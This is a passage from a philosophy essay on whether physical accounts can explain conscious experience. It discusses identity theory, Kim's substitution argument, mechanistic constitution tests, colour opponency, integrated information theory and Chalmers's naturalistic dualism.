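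The third candidate applies if pain is a general property that different creatures have in different ways. One could then ask why C-fibre firing amounts to pain in humans, but to answer, one would need to know what the general property is. If it turned out to be the property of being in some state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance, one could answer by showing that C-fibre firing is such a state in humans. Papineau says this explanation works the same way whether we learn what the general property is from evidence or from the concept of pain.

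The last candidate is pain's causal role. Injury causes pain, and pain makes people avoid things, because injury causes C-fibres to fire, their firing leads to avoidance, and pain is their firing. This explanation also works equally well however we learned of the identity.

Papineau concludes that nothing remains to be explained, and that people only feel otherwise because they have not fully accepted the identity. His list covers pain's causes and effects thoroughly. Levine would say that it omits the feel of pain, the one item he cares about, and Papineau would reply that asking why B has that feel is just asking why B is pain. If pain is B, Papineau seems to be right. But his reply only helps people who already have good reason to believe the identity, so it depends on the two arguments for that identity.

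### Kim's substitution

Kim once held the same view as Papineau. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, quotes Kim writing in 1966 that a correlation "cries out for an explanation", that an identity can provide one, and that it is nonsense to ask for an explanation of the identity. By 2005, in the book that Melnyk reviewed, Kim had decided that identities do not explain correlations, or anything else.

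It is easiest to see why by writing out the correlation:

For every x, x has E if and only if x has B.

Now suppose that identity theorists are right, and E is B. The two letters then stand for one property, so we can put "B" where "E" was:

For every x, x has B if and only if x has B.

That B goes with B is a truth of logic, whatever property B is. If a fact consists of certain things having certain properties, regardless of the words we use for them, then on the identity theory "pain goes with B" states the same fact as "B goes with B". The identity theorist set out to explain why pain goes with B, but the fact to be explained was only that B goes with B. Smart had made the same point when he denied that anything could correlate with itself.

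Bates's derivation looks like an answer because it starts from the identity and arrives at the correlation. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig respond by reordering the steps. It follows from logic alone that Ann has B if and only if she has B. We then use the premise that E is B to replace one "B" with "E". The conclusion is the same as Bates's, but the identity only changes the wording.

Kim thinks that identities always work like this, as "rewrite rules". Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig illustrate the idea with the French comics artist Jean Giraud, who also drew under the name Moebius. Suppose that geneticists can explain why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall. Anyone who learns that Moebius is Giraud can then explain why Moebius is 1.75 metres tall, but this is the same height, which the genetics had already explained. Or suppose that hearing a sudden loud noise causes fear, that the experience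 of the noise is activity in the auditory cortex, and that the fear is activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. If neuroscientists explain how the first activity causes the second, they have explained how the noise causes fear, and the identities let them restate that explanation in psychological terms. In both cases the identity at least gives a new description of something that has been explained, whereas in the case of the correlation there is no explanation to redescribe.

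### Three replies to Kim

Block replies that "explain" has two senses. Someone can know that some water froze without knowing that its molecules formed a lattice, even if these are one event. He thinks that explaining, like knowing, can depend on how we describe the event. In this sense, an explanation of why the lattice formed doesn't explain why the water froze until we add that the two events are identical. Block accepts that Kim is right about the other sense, in which explanation concerns only the facts and not how people represent them, but his argument needs only the first. This reply seems fair for freezing, although it makes the explanatory power of an identity depend partly on what people did not know beforehand.

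Hohwy argues that scientists start with evidence of a correlation, which can exist even if there turns out to be only one thing, and that the identity has to explain this evidence. Suppose a biographer has one file of Mark Twain's lecture dates and another of Samuel Clemens's hotel bills, and finds that, according to both, the two men were always in the same town. The agreement between the files needs explaining, even though it is trivial that a man is always where he is. Clemens could have been Twain's manager, but their being one man explains the agreement better than the alternatives do. Brain scans and people's reports of their experiences are also separate records, so it is sensible to ask why they match.

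Hohwy's reply seems to me the best of the three, because Kim's substitution can't make the match between two sets of records trivial.

Melnyk argues that even if identities explain nothing by themselves, an explanation that includes one can still be better than its rivals, because it posits one kind of thing where they posit two. Alternatively, identity theorists could drop the appeal to explanation and say that evidence favours whichever hypothesis fits the data with the fewest basic entities and laws.

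Eronen grants that identities can be explanatory, but denies that scientists use them to explain why two properties always occur together. McLaughlin's example is James Clerk Maxwell's proposal that light waves are electromagnetic waves. Eronen points out that Maxwell proposed this because the calculated speed of electromagnetic waves was very close to the measured speed of light, not because the two kinds of wave were always present together. Physicists could then test the proposal, and in the 1880s Heinrich Hertz showed that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

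Vision researchers have made a similar proposal. In the 1960s Barlow and Levick found rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light, and more strongly the brighter it was. Much later, other researchers found rare retinal cells that contain a pigment called melanopsin and behave in the same way. The two groups are probably the same cells, but when Eronen was writing nobody had yet shown that they share all their properties.

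According to Eronen, scientists don't usually infer that two properties are one just because they occur together. Fermions, a class of particles that includes electrons, all have half-integer spin, and everything with half-integer spin is a fermion. He says that being a fermion and having half-integer spin are still different properties. Identity theorists could reply that pain and B don't only occur together but also, as Papineau says, have the same causes and effects. This is a good answer to Eronen, but it relies on the causal role of pain, which brings identity theorists closer to the second argument.

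### Trivial correlations or brute identities

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig turn Kim's point into a dilemma for anyone who infers identities from correlations and adds that the identities need no explanation. As they reconstruct it, Papineau's reason for thinking identities need none is that if E is B, then the fact that E is B is just the fact that B is B. But by the same reasoning, the fact that E goes with B is just the fact that B goes with B, which needs no explanation either. The identity then can't be inferred as the best explanation of the correlation, because the correlation never needed explaining.

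Hill also argues that a true identity is necessary and that there is no explaining why a necessary truth is true. This too means that the correlation does not need explaining, because if E is necessarily B, then it is also necessary that whatever has one has the other.

An identity theorist could insist instead that the correlation is a substantial fact that needs explaining. By the same standard, the identity needs explaining too, and the identity theorists in question admit that they can't explain it. The identity is then a brute fact, like the dualist's laws, and it is hard to see why brute identities should explain the correlations better than brute laws. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) had made a similar complaint in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. They hold that experience can be reductively explained only if truths about experience follow a priori from physical truths.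 They accept that an identity is not a law of nature, but they say that an unexplained identity does the same job in a theory as a dualist's law, since both are unexplained principles added to the physical facts to get the facts about experience.

Identity theorists can answer the first half of the dilemma with Hohwy's distinction. Once we accept that E is B, the correlation is trivial, but we did not know this while we were deciding whether to accept it, and the agreement between scans and reports needed explaining. They can answer the second half by distinguishing what a theory leaves unexplained from what it adds to the world. A psychophysical law is an extra feature that nature could have lacked, whereas an identity adds nothing because E and B are the same thing.

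I find the first answer convincing but the second only partly so, since Chalmers and Jackson already grant the difference in what exists and object to the difference in what people understand. The matching records would look the same if dualism were true. So the best-explanation argument relies on simplicity, as Smart's did, and is subject to his condition that nothing else forces us to be dualists.

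The causal argument is in a better position. If we substitute "B" for "pain" in "pain made her turn on the tap", we get "B made her turn on the tap", which isn't trivial and which neuroscientists can explain. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig accept that this argument supports the identity well and that dualists have great difficulty matching it. They object that it doesn't suit identity theorists who think our concept of pain has nothing to do with its causal role. If we know what pain typically causes, we can combine these effects into a description of its role and return to the deduction that Lewis and Armstrong favoured.

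Papineau's discussion of water suggests an answer. People can know what pain does without this being part of their concept of pain, just as they know from observation that water expands when it freezes. They can use that knowledge to identify pain with B, and the identity still won't follow from the physical facts and the concept alone. This seems to rescue the argument. But the argument then shows that pain is physical without showing why it feels as it does, so anyone who uses it still needs the claim that identities need no explanation.

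### Can identities be explained after all?

Morris thinks identity theorists should give up that claim. If identities explain anything, he argues, they do so in Block's sense, by taking us from one way of thinking of a fact to another. For example, we might explain why water is present by saying that H2O is present and that water is H2O. But then we can also explain one identity by others. Morris's example is that Twain and Clemens are one man because each is Samuel Langhorne. Identity theorists can't object that this merely restates a trivial fact, since the same is true of their own explanations. Nor can they object that identities are necessary, because mathematicians explain necessary truths, and because the correlation identity theorists want to explain is also necessary if the identity is.

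Identity theorists lose less than one would expect by giving up the claim, because a good explanation can rely on something that itself needs explaining, as explanations that cite laws of nature often do. Morris even thinks they gain from it. Levine argued in 2001 that true identities never leave an intelligible question about why they hold, so if we can intelligibly ask why pain is B, this suggests that pain and B are distinct. That inference fails if such questions make sense about identities in general. Levine would then have to show that asking why pain is B is intelligible in some further way that asking why water is H2O is not.

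He would say that he has already shown this with heat, where the puzzle disappears once people understand the science. Morris admits that the explanations he has in mind are shallow. Being told that pain is whatever Jones is complaining about, and that Jones is complaining about B, would not help anyone who wondered why B hurts. So Morris's argument removes a reason for thinking that pain is not B, but does not answer Levine's original question.

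### One process and two ways of knowing it

If identity theory succeeded, there would be only B, which people can know about by feeling it or by measuring it. A physical account would not need to relate B to a separate E, as it does in step 1 of the argument. Nobody would need to explain how the brain produces pain or look for a law connecting the two. Any explanation of how B arises and what it does would also explain how pain arises and what it does. For example, a person who held a burnt hand under the tap because it hurt would be doing so because of B.

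Scientists would still have to find out which process B is. Most of what happens in a brain involves no experience, and Smart admitted that nobody knew what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from the rest. Knowing that pain is a brain process doesn't identify the difference, and an answer would have to include something about how the process works.

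## Accounts that explain experience by mechanism and structure

Mechanists think that explaining pain mostly means finding out how the brain process behind it works, and that nobody has to settle first whether the two are identical. They reject step 2, which says that if B and E are distinct, an account can establish only that they go together. The heart is distinct from the circulation of blood, but a cardiologist who describes the heart's valves, muscle and electrical signal has established far more than that the two go together. Mechanists hope that neuroscientists can do as much for experience.

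### When a part belongs to a mechanism

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head, and neuroscientists can fully explain how. Touch-sensitive neurons, including one named ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the motor neurons, and these make the muscles drive the worm backwards. The worm's gut is not part of this mechanism, so anyone who explains by mechanism needs a way to tell which parts of the worm matter.

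The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test in 2007, which he called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, set out its three conditions. Together they are enough to show that what a part does belongs to the mechanism for what the whole does:

1. The part is inside the whole.
2. Some change to what the part does changes what the whole does.
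3. Some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

ALML passes. If experimenters disable it, the worm fails to reverse, and if they make the worm reverse by tapping its head, ALML fires.

Conditions 2 and 3 seem to describe the part and the whole causing changes in each other, and critics object that this makes no sense because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that saying a whole sentence can't cause saying the first half of it. ALML's firing is likewise part of the worm's reversal, so the reversal can't cause it. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, regard the criticism of Craver's test as decisive.

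Craver and his co-authors answer by describing the reversal as a process that starts with the tap and ends with the backward movement. Experimenters never act on the whole. They act at one point in the process and measure at another, in three kinds of experiment:

- They tap the head with ALML disabled, and see whether the worm still reverses.
- They stimulate ALML directly, and see whether the worm reverses.
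- They tap the head, and see whether ALML fires as the worm reverses.

If all three come out as expected, ALML lies on the causal path from the tap to the movement. Craver and colleagues think belonging to a mechanism is just this "causal betweenness". They add that the part's activity must match across the experiments. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. The two results concern different activities, so they don't show that the bursts help turn the worm.

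A part can also fail the test even though it belongs to the mechanism. The myelin sheath insulates a nerve fibre, and signals travel more slowly without the sheath. But a passing signal has no detectable effect on the sheath's capacity to insulate, so condition 3 fails.

According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, the revised test escapes the charge of incoherence only by reducing constitution to causal mediation, in which one event affects another by way of a third. This hardly matters for the worm, because nobody thinks its reversal is anything more than the process from the tap to the movement. But people disagree about whether experience is anything more than such a process, so the reduction matters a great deal there.

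### The test applied to experience

Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, argues that consciousness researchers already reason this way. The face region in Tong's experiment is the best example. It becomes more active when people see a face, and damage to it can impair the experience of faces while sparing much of the rest of perception. When Rangarajan and colleagues (2014) applied an electric current to parts of this region in epilepsy patients, the patients' experience of faces changed but other aspects of their experience did not. A photograph of a face fails the test because altering someone's experience of it does not alter the photograph. Researchers can therefore class the photograph as a cause of the experience and the face region as part of its mechanism.

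This is already more than a correlation, because researchers learn from it what they can change and with what result. Mckilliam compares brain regions to the controls of a radio. The face region is like a volume knob, since different settings go with different experiences of faces. The first visual area of the cortex is more like an on-off switch, since it affects whether the knobs for vision work at all. Neither area is sufficient for experience by itself. Nobody expects a face region kept alive in a dish to see faces, and the brain can process a face without any experience of it. Mckilliam would therefore replace the search for the smallest sufficient set of processes with a search for whatever makes a systematic difference to experience.

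But passing the mutual manipulability test is not quite enough to show that a region constitutes an experience. When a rat uses its spatial memory to find its way through a maze, it also uses its motor cortex, which controls movement, and damage to the motor cortex stops the rat from getting through. This doesn't show that the motor cortex is part of spatial memory, because it may only help produce the running by which researchers detect the memory. Some brain regions might similarly be involved only in reporting an experience. Mckilliam concedes that mutual manipulability doesn't solve this problem and presupposes a solution to it.

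A further difficulty would remain even with better experiments. If a picture of a face replaces the tap, and the words "I see a face" replace the backward movement, then a face region that passes all three experiments lies on the causal path from the picture to the words. But concluding that the region partly constitutes the experience requires assuming that the experience is that process or some part of it. A dualist who thinks that B gives rise to E by a law of nature would predict the same results. Stimulating B would change both E and the report, and showing the picture would bring about B and, with it, E. Mckilliam counts it in favour of the approach that identity theorists and dualists can both accept that people change experiences by intervening in brains, but this neutrality is a drawback for anyone who hopes to refute step 2.

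Miller reaches a similar conclusion about experiments that switch off brain activity. If an experience disappears, the activity may have constituted it or merely supported it. If the experience remains, the activity may have been irrelevant, or it may have been one of several constituents, any of which would have been enough. Miller compares the search for the smallest set of activity sufficient for an experience to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower until it is about to fall. The remaining blocks may include mere supports, and some of the removed blocks may have been constituents. He thinks combining inhibition with stimulation might identify some constituents, but never all of them.

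Researchers can learn a lot from the test about which brain processes matter and how. In these accounts, physical processes explain experience. But inferring that a process is part of the experience because it is on the path to the report requires a premise about what experience is, and none of the experiments provides that premise.

### Kim's three steps

Jaegwon Kim, who thought that identities only restate explanations, had his own proposal for how a real explanation would go. He called it functional reduction. Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, quotes Kim's example of the gene:

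1. Define the thing by its causal task. A gene is whatever encodes and transmits genetic information.
2. Find what performs the task. On earth, this is DNA.
3. Explain how it does so. Molecular biologists can describe this in detail.

Kim also illustrates the first two steps with pain. Suppose being in pain is defined as being in a state that is caused by tissue damage and causes winces and groans. In humans, tissue damage causes C-fibre stimulation, which causes winces and groans. Jones's C-fibres are being stimulated, so Jones is in pain.

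Levine complained that deducing that Jones is in pain from the identity of pain with C-fibre firing would leave a puzzled person just as puzzled. Kim's deduction does better because, on his account, any state that does what pain does is a case of pain, so the link between pain and C-fibres follows from what C-fibres do. Melnyk reports that Kim considered this a major advantage over identity theory. Kim can explain why pain goes with a given brain state, whereas identity theorists reply that it is wrong to think there are two things to connect.

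Kim also requires that the premises of a reductive explanation not refer to the phenomenon being explained. This is the worry in step 5 of the argument, stated as a rule. The example meets this requirement if the definition is correct, because the other premises mention only C-fibres, damage, winces and groans.

Kim says little about the third step, which he leaves to the sciences. Endicott argues that it always leads to an explanation by parts. To explain how a brain region passes on signals, for example, researchers have to describe how molecules bind to receptors, channels open and sodium ions rush into the cell. Without such a description, it would be a brute fact that the region performs its task. So Kim's reduction needs a mechanism of the kind Craver describes, but it also includes a definition of what the mechanism has to do.

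Kim accepts the method for beliefs and desires but thinks it fails for experience at the definition step. As Melnyk explains, Kim agrees with Levine that the feel of pain has no functional definition, because one can conceive of itches that play the role of pain, and of people whose colour experiences are swapped. Kim also holds that mental properties can have effects only if they are functionally reducible, and concludes that the intrinsic qualities of experience cause nothing.

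Kim makes an exception for the similarities and differences between experiences. A driver for whom red and green have always been swapped still stops and goes at the right times, because the two colours only need to look different. This difference affects what the driver can tell apart, so one can define it by its effects and look for the brain processes that perform the task. How red looks in itself makes no difference to the driving. Kim therefore thinks physicalism is only nearly true, because it can account for the relations between experiences but not for the qualities that stand in those relations.

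This division may concede too much to physicalism. A sorting machine can tell tomatoes from lettuces, though presumably nothing looks like anything to it. A definition in terms of sorting therefore picks out a difference between two states, which is a difference between experiences only if the states are experiences. If the definition says they are, the premises refer to experience, which Kim's rule forbids.

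Melnyk objects to Kim's assumption that people must be able to work out a functional definition by thinking about the concept. Scientists might instead discover that pain is a functional property, as they discovered what water is, and that discovery would explain the correlation just as well. This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that pain is that property and not something that merely occurs with it. It therefore faces the same difficulties that identity theorists face in inferring identities from correlations.

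### Why nothing looks reddish green

Colour is the best example of how relations between experiences can be explained. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, and orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but nothing in ordinary life looks both reddish and greenish. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering suggested that this is because the visual system treats red and green as one pair of opposites and blue and yellow as another.

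The eye has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. They respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. If L, M and S stand for the strengths of their responses, a simplified version of the theory says that later cells compute two differences:

red–green signal = L − M

blue–yellow signal = S − (L + M)/2

When the first signal is above zero, things look reddish, and when it is below zero, they look greenish. The signal can't be above and below zero at once, so nothing looks reddish green. The second signal can vary while the first stays above zero, which is why there are both bluish and yellowish reds. The theory also explains some after-images. Staring at a red patch reduces the sensitivity of the L cones more than that of the M cones, so a white page then makes the first signal fall below zero and looks greenish.

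The theory needs some qualification, because the cells that physiologists have found early in the visual pathway match Hering's pairs only roughly. In 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida also reported that some people saw a reddish green when an eye tracker kept the border between a red and a green stripe fixed on the retina. The exclusion of reddish green therefore seems to be a feature of normal vision and not an absolute limit on experience.

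Even so, this is much more than a correlation, because it explains what people can experience by how cells combine signals, and it applies to combinations of colours that nobody has tested. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026) reviews similar findings in other senses. When researchers represent patterns of brain activity as points in a space, the distances between the points often match how similar people judge the experiences to be. For instance, pitch has a cyclic structure in the brain, and listeners hear notes an octave apart as alike.

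In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë distinguish comparative explanatory gaps from the absolute gap. A comparative gap concerns why some brain activity goes with one experience rather than another, such as seeing rather than hearing, or red rather than green. The absolute gap concerns why the activity goes with any experience at all.

Hurley and Noë try to close only the comparative gaps, by looking at both the brain and its interactions with the body and surroundings. Their evidence comes from cases in which signals reach an unusual part of the cortex. When people blind from an early age read Braille, for example, signals from their fingers reach cortex that processes vision in sighted people, yet the blind readers feel the dots rather than see them. In such cases, a region's location does not determine what kind of experience accompanies its activity, so Hurley and Noë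 try to explain the kind of experience by how the activity changes as a person moves and touches things.

Opponent processing narrows the comparative gap for colour but can't close it alone. If the pairing were swapped, so that signals above zero went with green and signals below zero with red, reddish green would still be impossible, because a signal can't be above and below zero at once. Other asymmetries may rule out such a swap. For example, yellows are most vivid when light, and blues when darker. With enough of these asymmetries, there might be only one way to match brain states to colours that preserved all the relations. Researchers could then say that a state goes with red because only red has the right relations to everything else.

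The absolute gap would remain. Television engineers also encode colour as differences between signals, and few people think a television sees. Smith likewise does not try to explain why the brain states described in the review are felt.

The colour example explains why there is no experience of reddish green, but it relies on a premise that is itself about experience, namely that signals above zero go with reddish experiences and signals below zero with greenish ones. Without that premise, the physiology implies only that a number can't be both above and below zero. The premise is harmless for explaining why experiences are related as they are, but it doesn't help explain why there are any experiences.

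### Explanatory correlates and how-tests

The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Gerald Edelman wanted to build this kind of explanation into the search for neural correlates. They asked for explanatory correlates of consciousness, which researchers can test by experiment and that "account for key properties of conscious experience". Seth's main example is that a conscious scene is both a unified whole and one of a vast number of possible scenes. He therefore looks for brain activity that is both highly integrated and highly varied.

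Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, is cautious about the word "explanatory". A false account can still be an explanation, though not a good one, and a brain process might resemble an experience by coincidence. Fink therefore suggests that accounting for a property of experience requires at least being able to predict it, so that new data can refute a claim about a neural correlate.

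Researchers can use brain data to predict which systems are conscious, when a system is conscious, what it is conscious of, or how the experience feels. Fink calls tests of this last kind of prediction how-tests and prefers them. One can predict when an experience occurs without learning anything about its character. Fink compares this to the dark line that can appear on a pregnant woman's belly, from which one can predict a birth within months but not the colour of the baby's hair.

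In a how-test for colour, researchers might record a person's brain activity while the person looks at some shades, then find a rule that connects distances between the activity patterns with the person's judgements of similarity. They would then record the activity for new shades, predict which ones will look most alike, and check this against the person's judgements. If the prediction fails, they should give up the rule.

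A rule of this kind requires the brain states and the experiences to have matching structures. Fink accepts this and calls the resulting view direct neurophenomenal structuralism. It ties experience to the brain more closely than the claim that experiences can't differ unless brains do. Researchers can also use it to decide where to look and what would count against their hypotheses, which they can't do with correlations alone.

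Fink doesn't claim that how-tests close the explanatory gap. The tests also rely on first-person methods, because only the person who sees the shades can say which ones look alike. Experience therefore provides the data that the prediction has to fit, and the brain data are meant to explain it, but it isn't among the causes that the theory describes. Still, a dualist could run the same tests and expect the same results, since laws connecting brains to experiences might well preserve structure.

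### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi and his colleagues reverse the usual order by starting with experience and asking what a physical system would have to be like to match it. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) argue that other scientists wrongly insist that the thing they explain must be objective. They say that explanations should be objective, but that the thing to explain here is how experience feels, and that explaining attention, memory or report instead addresses a different question.

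Their alternative, integrated information theory, begins with the claim that every experience exists for its own subject and is specific, unified, definite and structured. Tononi and his colleagues translate these features into requirements on a physical system. They describe the system by its cause–effect power, meaning what its parts can do to one another, and this gives them a causal structure. They conjecture an "explanatory identity" between this structure and the experience, meaning that every property of the experience corresponds to a property of the causal structure, "with no additional ingredients". They use a number, Φ (phi), to measure how much consciousness there is.

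Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, work this out for the feeling of space. When a reader sees a word on a page, it seems to occupy a region, which they call a spot. They list the relations that make spots feel extended:

- A spot includes smaller spots, and larger ones include it.
- It overlaps its neighbours, and the overlap is itself a spot.
- Two overlapping spots together make up a larger spot that contains both and nothing else.

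Each spot also "points to itself", in that it seems simply to be here or there, whereas a moment in time seems to point away from itself towards other moments.

On the physical side, an example is a row of units, A to H, each connected in both directions to its neighbours. The present state of C, D and E together constrains what those three units were doing a moment ago and what they will do next. Their cause and effect fall on the same three units, which is the causal counterpart of a spot pointing to itself. The group CDE also overlaps the group DEF. Their overlap, DE, is itself a group, and together they make up CDEF, so the groups have the same relations to one another as the spots do. If the connections run in only one direction, the cause and effect fall on different units. Grasso and colleagues use this structure to account for the feeling that time flows.

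Researchers can test the theory. Its account of space requires grid-like connections, which parts of the early visual cortex have. Grasso and colleagues predict that altering this structure should change how space feels, even if the brain's activity and the person's behaviour stay comparable. They admit that they have no full account of colours or the sound of a flute, because introspection can't break such qualities into parts. The theory is therefore weakest on the experiences that philosophers usually use as examples.

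Identity theorists usually have to say that their identities need no explanation. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, think researchers can explain why a brain process and an experience fit by starting with the structure of the experience and translating it into causal terms. They say that if researchers start with the brain process instead and find that it corresponds to an experience, the match will always feel like a brute fact.

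This explains why the structures match, but they match partly because the researchers chose the causal relations to mirror the experience, just as a mapmaker draws a map to match a city. Finding this structure in the brain regions involved in feeling space, and not in others, would be a real discovery. But it is still a conjecture that a system with the structure has the experience, and a matching structure alone does not show that it does.

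Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, find a deeper tension. Tononi and his colleagues hold that experience exists in the fullest sense, and that physical things are constructs that conscious observers use to make sense of what they find. Yet they also explain experience by physical cause–effect power, which on their own view depends on experience for its existence. Signorelli and colleagues also point out that translating the claims about experience into physical terms adds content, because the first claim is only that experience exists, while its physical counterpart is that the system has causal power.

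This is also not a mechanistic explanation in Craver's sense. Signorelli and colleagues note that proponents use "mechanism" for a set of units in a certain state, which links possible past states of the system to possible future ones. Biologists use the word for parts that work together to produce something. In one of the proponents' examples, two networks are equally good at controlling where an eye looks, but only one has the structure that goes with seeing space. Each network's physical workings fully explain what it does, so it is unclear what the experience adds.

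Integrated information theory explicitly takes experience as both its starting point and the thing to be explained. Its proponents think this order is correct because, in their view, people know experience directly and infer everything physical.

### Chalmers's objection and Hardcastle's reply

David Chalmers has a general objection to all such accounts, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical accounts describe structure and function, meaning how things are arranged and what they do.
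2. From truths about structure and function, one can derive only further truths about structure and function.
3. That a state feels like something is not a truth about structure and function.
4. So no physical account can explain why the state feels like something.

Even if the objection is right, physical accounts can explain much, including how people tell colours apart and why nothing looks reddish green. The objection also fits Kim's conclusion that functional reduction can explain the relations between experiences but nothing more about them.

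Tononi and his colleagues reject premise 3. Hendren and colleagues sum up their view as "all quality is structure". This is fairly plausible for space, because once we have described how regions include, overlap and adjoin one another, it is hard to say what else there is to the feeling of extension. It is much less plausible for nausea or the smell of coffee, and the theory has not yet described a structure for either. Even for space, Chalmers could ask why a causal structure should be felt when a drawing of the same relations is not.

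In *The Why of Consciousness*, Hardcastle questions what Chalmers expects of an explanation. She imagines that scientists have found the component of the brain, C, that is conscious experience. In her view, a complete theory would identify C and explain both the structure of experience and what being conscious does for an animal. Chalmers would still ask why C should be conscious. Hardcastle will not call C's being conscious a brute fact, because people accept only a few basic facts as brute, and a fact about brains is not one of them.

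Hardcastle instead compares Chalmers to a "water-mysterian", who accepts all of chemistry but still wants to know why water is H2O. The mysterian claims he can imagine water made of something else and thinks chemists have left out "the wateriness of water". A "life-mysterian" similarly accepts the biology but asks about "the aliveness of life". Hardcastle thinks nothing more anyone could say would satisfy such people, and that scientists needn't try. She argues that explanations are for people who share certain questions and standards, and that Chalmers doesn't share the materialists'.

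The comparison with life supports her position less than it seems to. People who doubted that living things were physical wondered how matter could grow, reproduce and repair itself. These are all things organisms do, so biologists answered the doubts by explaining how organisms do them. Chalmers's question remains even after scientists have explained everything that brains do. Someone who accepted all of biology but still found life mysterious would have trouble saying what "aliveness" was, whereas someone who asks why a burn hurts can point to the pain.

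Hardcastle allows that consciousness might be different from water for a less interesting reason. People find water-mysterians absurd because they can fit water into a large body of chemistry and physics, and scientists do not yet have a comparable framework for the mind. Today's intuitions about what a brain could explain may therefore be weak evidence. This is her strongest point, because Levine also relied on what people find conceivable, which can change as they learn more. But it is only a reason to wait for an explanation.

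She is more confident about what the explanation will look like. In the cognitive and biological sciences, she says, to explain something just is to uncover "the appropriate parallels between the phenomena and the physical system". Some of her own examples do more than state parallels. Biologists explain the electrical balance of a neuron by the ions that flow in and out of it, and anyone who understands the flows can see why the balance results. A list of which brain states go with which experiences doesn't show why they go together. If a list were enough, dualists could also claim to have explained consciousness, because the laws they propose state the same parallels.

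## Accounts that take experience as basic

Naturalistic dualists agree that a list of which brain states go with which experiences explains very little. They hold that the brain process B and the pain E are distinct, and that nobody will ever derive E from B. They conclude that experience is a basic feature of the world, and that researchers should explain the list by looking for the laws that connect experience to everything else, as physicists do for other basic features.

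### From failed reduction to basic laws

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function. He proposes treating experience as basic, like mass, charge and space-time, and names this view naturalistic dualism. His precedent is electromagnetism. When nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism by the mechanical processes they already knew, James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and worked out laws for them. Physicists still don't explain charge by anything simpler, but they have a detailed theory of what it does.

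In its simplest form, a law connecting brains and experiences would look like this:

Whatever is in physical state P has experience E.

A law linking the brain to experience resembles the correlation that neuroscientists start from. But the correlation holds among cases that have occurred, while the law also covers cases that never occur, such as what Jones would have felt if he had touched the stove.

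E follows from P together with the psychophysical law, but not from P alone, and the law doesn't turn P into E. Gravity works the same way. Nothing in the idea of two bodies a certain distance apart implies that they attract each other, and someone who knew only their masses and positions could not work out the force between them. With Newton's law added, the force follows.

Levine's complaint about deducing Jones's pain from the firing of C-fibres applies here too, since the deduction may leave people as puzzled as before. The philosopher Eugene Mills objected that Chalmers was offering only a sophisticated set of correlations. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers answers that a Newton who cared only about correlations would have compiled tables of how long apples take to fall from different heights. Newton instead explained all those times with one simple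 force. He did not explain why the force exists, and some people objected, but nobody now denies that he explained why apples fall. Chalmers hopes to explain the many pairings of brain states with experiences by a few much simpler laws.

He admits that this is weaker than the explanation of genes by DNA, where the facts about genes follow from the chemistry. He calls deriving experience from the physical the "impossible problem", but thinks he can still explain how and why experiences arise from brains if he can use laws that mention experience.

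### What the laws might be

Chalmers suggests two principles that any such laws should respect. One is structural coherence. He uses "awareness" in a purely functional sense, for information that a system can use directly to control its behaviour and, if it has language, to report. People are conscious of whatever they are aware of in this sense, according to the principle, and the structure of the experience matches the structure of the awareness. For example, the colours people see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Similarly, an emotion that feels stronger has a greater effect on later processing.

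Researchers rely on this principle, usually without stating it, when they explain why nothing looks reddish green. Chalmers accepts such explanations but grants that the principle does not rule out an inverted spectrum.

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2011), in *Three Philosophical Problems about Consciousness and Their Possible Resolution*, tries to explain why each sensation goes with a particular brain process. He imagines a vast, smoothly varying space of all possible sensations, of which human sensations occupy a few small regions, and a second space of all possible sentient brain processes. He proposes that only one point-by-point matching of the two spaces preserves the smooth and linear variation, and that this is why red goes with its brain process and not with the one for green.

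The proposal requires the space of sensations to have no symmetry, meaning no way of rearranging the sensations that preserves the structure. If f is a matching that preserves the structure and g is such a rearrangement, then f∘g (g followed by f) is another matching that preserves it. So f is the only one if and only if the space has no symmetry. The colours that people see do have asymmetries, but nobody knows whether the space of all possible sensations does. Even a unique matching would settle only which sensations go with which processes, not why there are any sensations, a question Maxwell thinks has no answer.

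Chalmers's other principle is organisational invariance. It states that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever material they consist of. He defends it with a thought experiment:

1. Suppose the principle is false. A silicon copy of a brain, in which one chip does exactly the job of each neuron, experiences blue where the brain experiences red.
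2. Replace the neurons with chips one at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems, A and B, that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences.
3. Take the circuit in which A differs from B. Install the silicon version in A next to the neural one, with a switch between them.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. By assumption, the system's experience changes from red to blue and back.
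5. The two circuits affect the rest of the system identically, so it can't notice the change, or even have the thought that something odd has happened.

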